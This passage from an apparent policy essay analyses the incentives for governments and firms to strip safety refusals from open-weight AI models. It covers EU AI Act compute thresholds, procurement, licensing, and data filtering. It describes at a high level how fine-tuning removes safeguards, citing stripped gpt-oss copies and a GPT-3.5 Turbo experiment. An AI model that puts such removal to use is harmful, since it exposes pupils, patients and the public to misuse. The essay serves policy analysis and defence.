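The table shows the simplest version, in which safety is the only quality that matters and revenue rises with it. It uses the paper's cost figures and minimums but fixes the revenue split at half each to keep the arithmetic short.

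| Minimum safety | Supplier contributes | Adopter adds | Final safety | Supplier's gain | Adopter's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49, adopter only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the supplier, 1 for the adopter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A weak safety minimum that applies only to the adopter makes the final product slightly less safe than no minimum. The supplier stops investing in safety because it knows the adopter must reach a safety level of 0.49. The adopter then does all the safety work and gets almost none of the gain. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum reduces safety in every game of this type where both players get part of the revenue.

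Rules for both sides can leave everyone better off. Each side would like to invest more if it could be sure the other would too, and the regulator provides that assurance.

This is a useful warning for a country that regulates only its own ministries and contractors, but it doesn't show whether they will strip safeguards. The adopter in this game can add safety but can't reduce it. Both players also earn more from a safer product, which rules out the gain *G* by assumption. And a small country may have no power to set a minimum safety level for a foreign supplier, in which case it couldn't use the rules covering both supplier and adopter, which work best in the table.

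### When the EU treats a modifier as a provider

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. A public authority can be a provider, and so can a company or agency outside the EU.

A team that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test in the European Commission's (2025) guidelines is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

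Few national projects come close. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, further training took 8.4 × 10²² operations, about 1.3 percent of the computing needed to train the model from scratch.

The result can change if the supplier doesn't disclose how much computing it used to train the original model. When a modifier neither knows that figure nor can estimate it, the Commission replaces the test with a fixed number. For an ordinary model, the number is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations, or about 3.3 × 10²², which the same training run would exceed. An adopter could therefore acquire legal duties because its supplier withheld the figure, though most suppliers publish enough for a reasonable estimate.

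A modifier that becomes a provider has to document its changes (not the whole model), adopt a copyright policy and summarise the data it added. If the base model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the modifier also has to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.

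These rules are poorly suited to catching stripping. Further training of the same 70-billion-parameter model on a million tokens takes:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁶ = 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

That is about one fifteen-millionth of the original training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise notes that the most dangerous modifications fall below any significant computing threshold. The European Commission might still argue that a stripped model poses a significantly different systemic risk, since the one-third test is only indicative. But according to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which the FAQ ties to the one-third test. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

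An adopter that builds a model into a product and sells it in the EU also counts as the model's provider if the supplier has clearly ruled out the model's use on the EU market. Llama 4 is a difficult case because Meta denies rights to EU-based companies but lets people in the EU use products that others have built. If that counted as a clear exclusion, a Serbian firm selling a Llama 4 assistant in Austria would be responsible for a model whose training data it had never seen.

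The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office prefers to start with technical talks and use formal powers when those fail (CADE, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*). For now, enforcement raises *H* for suppliers and perhaps a few very large modifiers.

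A newer EU rule affects stripping more directly. It bans AI systems that lack reasonable measures against generating child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The ban applies to finished systems and has no computing threshold, so a firm that removes the safeguards from an image model and sells it in the EU can break the law however little training it did. The same package of amendments delayed the duties for high-risk uses, such as critical infrastructure and border control, until December 2027.

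### Procurement

Public buyers can raise *H* without a new law by making safeguards a condition of their contracts. A health ministry, for example, could require vendors to pass misuse tests on the exact files they will run, and reserve the right to cancel the contract if a vendor later weakens the safeguards. If the contract is worth 10 and the vendor sees a 15 percent chance of getting caught, *H* rises by 1.5. This raises the hedged adopter's total from 3 to 4.5, which exceeds its gain of 4, so it keeps the safeguards.

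CFG has proposed a milder policy for the EU, where public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year. When products have equivalent capabilities, public buyers would prefer those with demonstrated safety evaluations. CFG also wants buyers to favour European developers of open-weight models and to insist on being able to leave proprietary systems. Those two measures would reduce dependence, and therefore *F*, which makes the safety criterion more important.

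Procurement rules influence contractors and telecom operators more easily than a ministry's own engineers, who have no contract to lose. The rules can also weaken safeguards. A defence ministry might ask for a model that never refuses, which raises *G* for every bidder. A buyer that tests only the service it pays for leaves the weights its vendor publishes untested. It could extend the tests to those weights, which would also protect people abroad.

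### How suppliers respond

Suppliers that compete for adopters have reason to offer looser licence terms. Google moved Gemma 4 to Apache 2.0, Alibaba did the same with the Qwen3 weights it published, and Nvidia dropped its guardrail clause. Each change gave the supplier fewer legal grounds to object if an adopter strips a model's safeguards.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of competition over two periods. In the first, an established supplier sets a licence fee and decides how open to make its model, and an adopter adapts that model and gains experience with it. A rival supplier enters in the second. Openness helps the adopter in the first period but makes the rival's model easier to adopt in the second.

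The established supplier's best strategy depends on how much the adopter's experience ties it to the model:

| Tie to the supplier's model | Fee | Openness | What happens when the rival arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | High | Full | The adopter leaves |
| Stronger | High | Restricted | The adopter stays |
| Very strong | Low | Greater, but still partial | The adopter stays |

An adopter that can take its experience to another model is harder for the supplier to keep. AI Singapore's reusable data and tests are an example of such experience. Xu and colleagues leave out safeguards, and most ministries pay no licence fee, so their model is only indirectly relevant to whether adopters strip safeguards. It does suggest that a supplier trying to keep adopters will avoid giving them reasons to leave, such as a dispute over refusals they have removed.

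EU law gives suppliers another reason to drop the licence terms that would let them act against misuse. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some documentation duties, but only if the licence requires no more of users than attribution and sharing on comparable terms. A supplier that attaches a use policy, as Meta does, loses the exemption.

Whether a supplier takes the reward probably depends on how good its models are. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study a regulator that defines "open source" and penalises models that don't meet the definition, in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. They find that the better the base model, the more its supplier prefers to keep it closed, because the supplier can sell access without an adopter's improvements. An exemption of modest value may therefore persuade a company to release a small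 model openly but not its flagship.

Suppliers can also make safeguards harder to remove. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filter dangerous material out of the training data, so the model has less to reveal if someone removes its refusals. To restore the knowledge, an adopter would have to find the material and train on it, which raises *C*. CFG points out that specialised data in fields such as biosecurity is often harder to get than the models themselves. Filtering works better against misuse that requires rare technical knowledge than against misuse such as writing a convincing scam letter, which needs only ordinary language skills. It can also hinder legitimate adopters, such as public-health laboratories.

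A supplier might also release a model in stages. Özcan and colleagues propose that stronger models should need stronger evidence of safety before release, and that some weights should go only to verified users. The supplier would then know who holds a copy and could refuse to provide the next version. This would raise both *q* and *F*, giving adopters more reason to keep the safeguards. It would also make them more exposed, and a government that disliked this could move to a supplier that did not verify its users.

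OpenAI's gpt-oss shows how difficult it is for one company to maintain safeguards on its own. In July 2025 the company delayed the release for more safety tests and trained a version to carry out malicious tasks, to see how dangerous it could become. It concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than those already available. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similar models within weeks, without comparable evaluations. Despite OpenAI's testing, hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed also appeared.

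### If anyone can remove the safeguards

Even when safeguards in open weights are easy to remove, an adopter's exposure to its supplier can decide whether it strips them, because easy removal affects only *C*. If *C* is zero in the original example, the right-hand side is 2 + 2 = 4, which equals *G*, so the adopter is indifferent. It has no reason to strip if *F* is 20 or more, but if *F* is 5 the total falls to 2.5 and it strips.

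The sceptic is right about criminals. They have no relationship with the supplier to protect, and the harm they cause falls on others, so for them the right-hand side is little more than *C*. Even if a ministry keeps its model's refusals, criminals can use a copy of a model that someone else has stripped, or strip the ministry's model themselves once it is public.

The ministry's choice matters more for everyone else. Pupils, patients and officials use the assistant they are given, and few of them would know how to change it. Small companies that build on a national model will often leave its safeguards unchanged. In a language that the big models handle poorly, the national model may be the only one that works well and the only one that reliably refuses harmful requests.

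Further training can also remove safeguards from closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 experiment that did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could adapt through the company's own service. OpenAI could inspect the training examples and close the customer's account, while the supplier of a downloaded model may never learn that anyone has changed it.
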